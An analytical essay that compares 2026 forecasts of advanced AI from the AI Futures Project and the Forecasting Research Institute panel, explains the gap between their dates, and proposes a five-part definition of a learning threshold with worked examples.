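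Two of the best-known forecasts of 2026 state their milestones carefully. One comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and the other from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

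Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the Project's forecast. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table shows their forecast for a broader milestone next to the panel's:

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
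| Date of forecast | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Level | Better than top human experts | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals |
| Tasks | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Cost limit | None stated | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
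| Forecast | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

In the middle of the Project's range, its even-odds date is about the end of 2027, some 22 years before the experts' median.

Some of the gap comes from when the forecasts were made. The April comments on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) confirm a reader's understanding that the forecast gave about even odds of expert-level AI by July 2029. Eli Lifland's own median was then about mid-2033. The Project's dates therefore moved by roughly one and a half to five and a half years between April and November. If the panel's median had moved as much, it would now be between 2044 and 2048, and that would close at most a quarter of the gap.

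The level required can't explain the rest, because the Project gives the earlier date for the *higher* level. But the panel's milestone is stricter in other respects. Its wording is "every" rather than the Project's "virtually all", so one occupation is enough to delay it. The system must also be on sale at a limited price, and panellists must then agree that it exists, which could take time. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* similarly criticises an earlier question to the same panel for asking what panellists would say in 2030 rather than how likely the event was.

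The effect of these differences in wording is hard to quantify, but other surveys give some idea of its size. On one day in October 2025, the Metaculus community expected "weakly general" AI in August 2027 and general AI in October 2033, six years later. Aguilera Briones cites a survey with a much larger gap, in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

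The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The panel's question has no such assumption, so a panellist who expected governments to intervene had reason to give a later date. However, the panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes them earlier than unconditional dates would be. The median expert gives only an 80 per cent chance that this condition is met, so for an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. Experts give conditional probabilities of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between those dates reaches 62.5 per cent around 2057.

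If we allow six years for wording, as on Metaculus, and 1.5 to 5.5 years for the date, 10 to 15 years of the original gap remain. This rough division suggests that about half to two thirds of the gap comes from the forecasters' different expectations about AI progress, including the chance of a slowdown.

Their expectations differ partly because they interpret test scores differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone who doubts that scores reflect the abilities that matter can expect them to rise quickly and still expect advanced AI to arrive late. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. To forecast from those signs that AI will do virtually all cognitive work, they need either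 something like Greenblatt's inference or automated researchers who go on to build a better learner.

Recent results favour people who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In April and May 2026, the panel's median forecasts for METR's measure at the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours, but the Mythos preview reached that range before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project also underestimated progress. In August, its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as Lifland and colleagues now think it is.

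These results are a good reason to distrust the panel's later dates, but they give weaker support to the claim about learning. Most of the evidence concerns software and AI research, where feedback is fast and plentiful. So far, it is also consistent with expecting rapid progress in those fields and slow progress in psychotherapy.

### A definition in five parts

A usable definition of "sufficiently smart" has to state five quantities:

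1. The set of skills, S.
2. The level required in each skill, Q.
3. The resources allowed for learning, R, such as attempts, calendar time, computing and money.
4. The starting knowledge, K.
5. The share of the skills that must succeed, p.

A learner is sufficiently smart, relative to these choices, if

(number of skills in S that it brings to level Q, starting from K and using at most R) / (number of skills in S) ≥ p

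The panel's milestone specifies S, Q and p. It limits the cost of running the finished system but not the cost of training it. It doesn't specify K, because a test of performance doesn't need to. The suggestion of one month's training for the median human comes closer to specifying R, but it would still need to define what the AI may use.

Consider an imaginary system that starts with everything on the public web. To become as good as an average worker with a year's experience, it needs:

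- 200 hours of practice for each of 500 office jobs that people have documented well
- 20,000 hours for each of 100 office jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge
- 200,000 hours for each of 400 manual jobs

Suppose one copy can practise a job for 1,000 hours in six months, the same as a human trainee. A hundred copies that pool everything they learn then get 100,000 hours of practice at each job. We start with a setting that covers the 600 office jobs, allows six months and 100 copies per job, and requires success in 90 per cent of jobs. The verdict changes as we change the setting:

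| Setting | Jobs learned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 600 of 600 (100%) | Passes |
| One copy per job | 500 of 600 (83%) | Fails |
| One copy per job, 80% required | 500 of 600 (83%) | Passes |
| 100 copies, manual jobs included | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | Fails |

The system is the same in every row. Starting knowledge matters as well. If the system had not read the documentation and needed 5,000 hours for each of the 500 easier jobs, a single copy would learn none of them in six months.

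To predict when AI will affect office employment, a forecaster should allow the hundred copies, because companies will use them if they can, but should allow only one copy to judge whether the system learns as efficiently as a person. Two forecasters who chose different rows could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it was "sufficiently smart".

### Merits and faults of a learning threshold

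The main advantage of a learning threshold is that it covers jobs nobody has tested. Suppose that after the developer has finished the system, an examiner draws 29 jobs at random from a long list, and the system learns all 29 within the limits. A system that could learn only 90 per cent of the jobs on the list would have less than a 5 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of doing this. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident, without testing the remaining jobs, that the system could learn more than 90 per cent of the list.

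A performance test allows the same inference about skills the system already has, but not about jobs that change or don't exist yet. A learning test gives some evidence about those jobs too, if they resemble the jobs on the list. However, to be equally confident that the system could learn 99 per cent of the list, the examiner would need about 300 successes in a row.

The inference also fails if the developer knows what the test will contain. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* warns that AI teams end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of test questions. It proposes that a human judge design the work tasks and keep them secret from both the AI and its human competitor. Developers then can't train on the answers, but they can still train on the general form of the test, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles. If every test is a one-day task on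 a computer, developers will build systems that learn well under those conditions. Examiners can make this harder by varying the length of the tests and the kind of feedback, but that soon becomes expensive.

A pure learning threshold also ignores the skills a system already has. Suppose system A can do 95 of 100 jobs and can't learn the other five, while system B can do 20 and could learn 70 more within six months. B is the better learner, but A would affect more workers on the day of its release. A forecaster who waited for a system that learns like B would miss most of that effect.

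The five-part definition can allow for this by counting a skill the system already has as one that takes no resources to learn. A would then score 95 per cent and B 90. The forecaster should also report how much of each score comes from learning, because the two scores would change differently as jobs change. If a tenth of the jobs changed so much each year that old skills no longer worked, A could do only about 56 of the 100 after five years, while B could relearn most of the jobs that changed.
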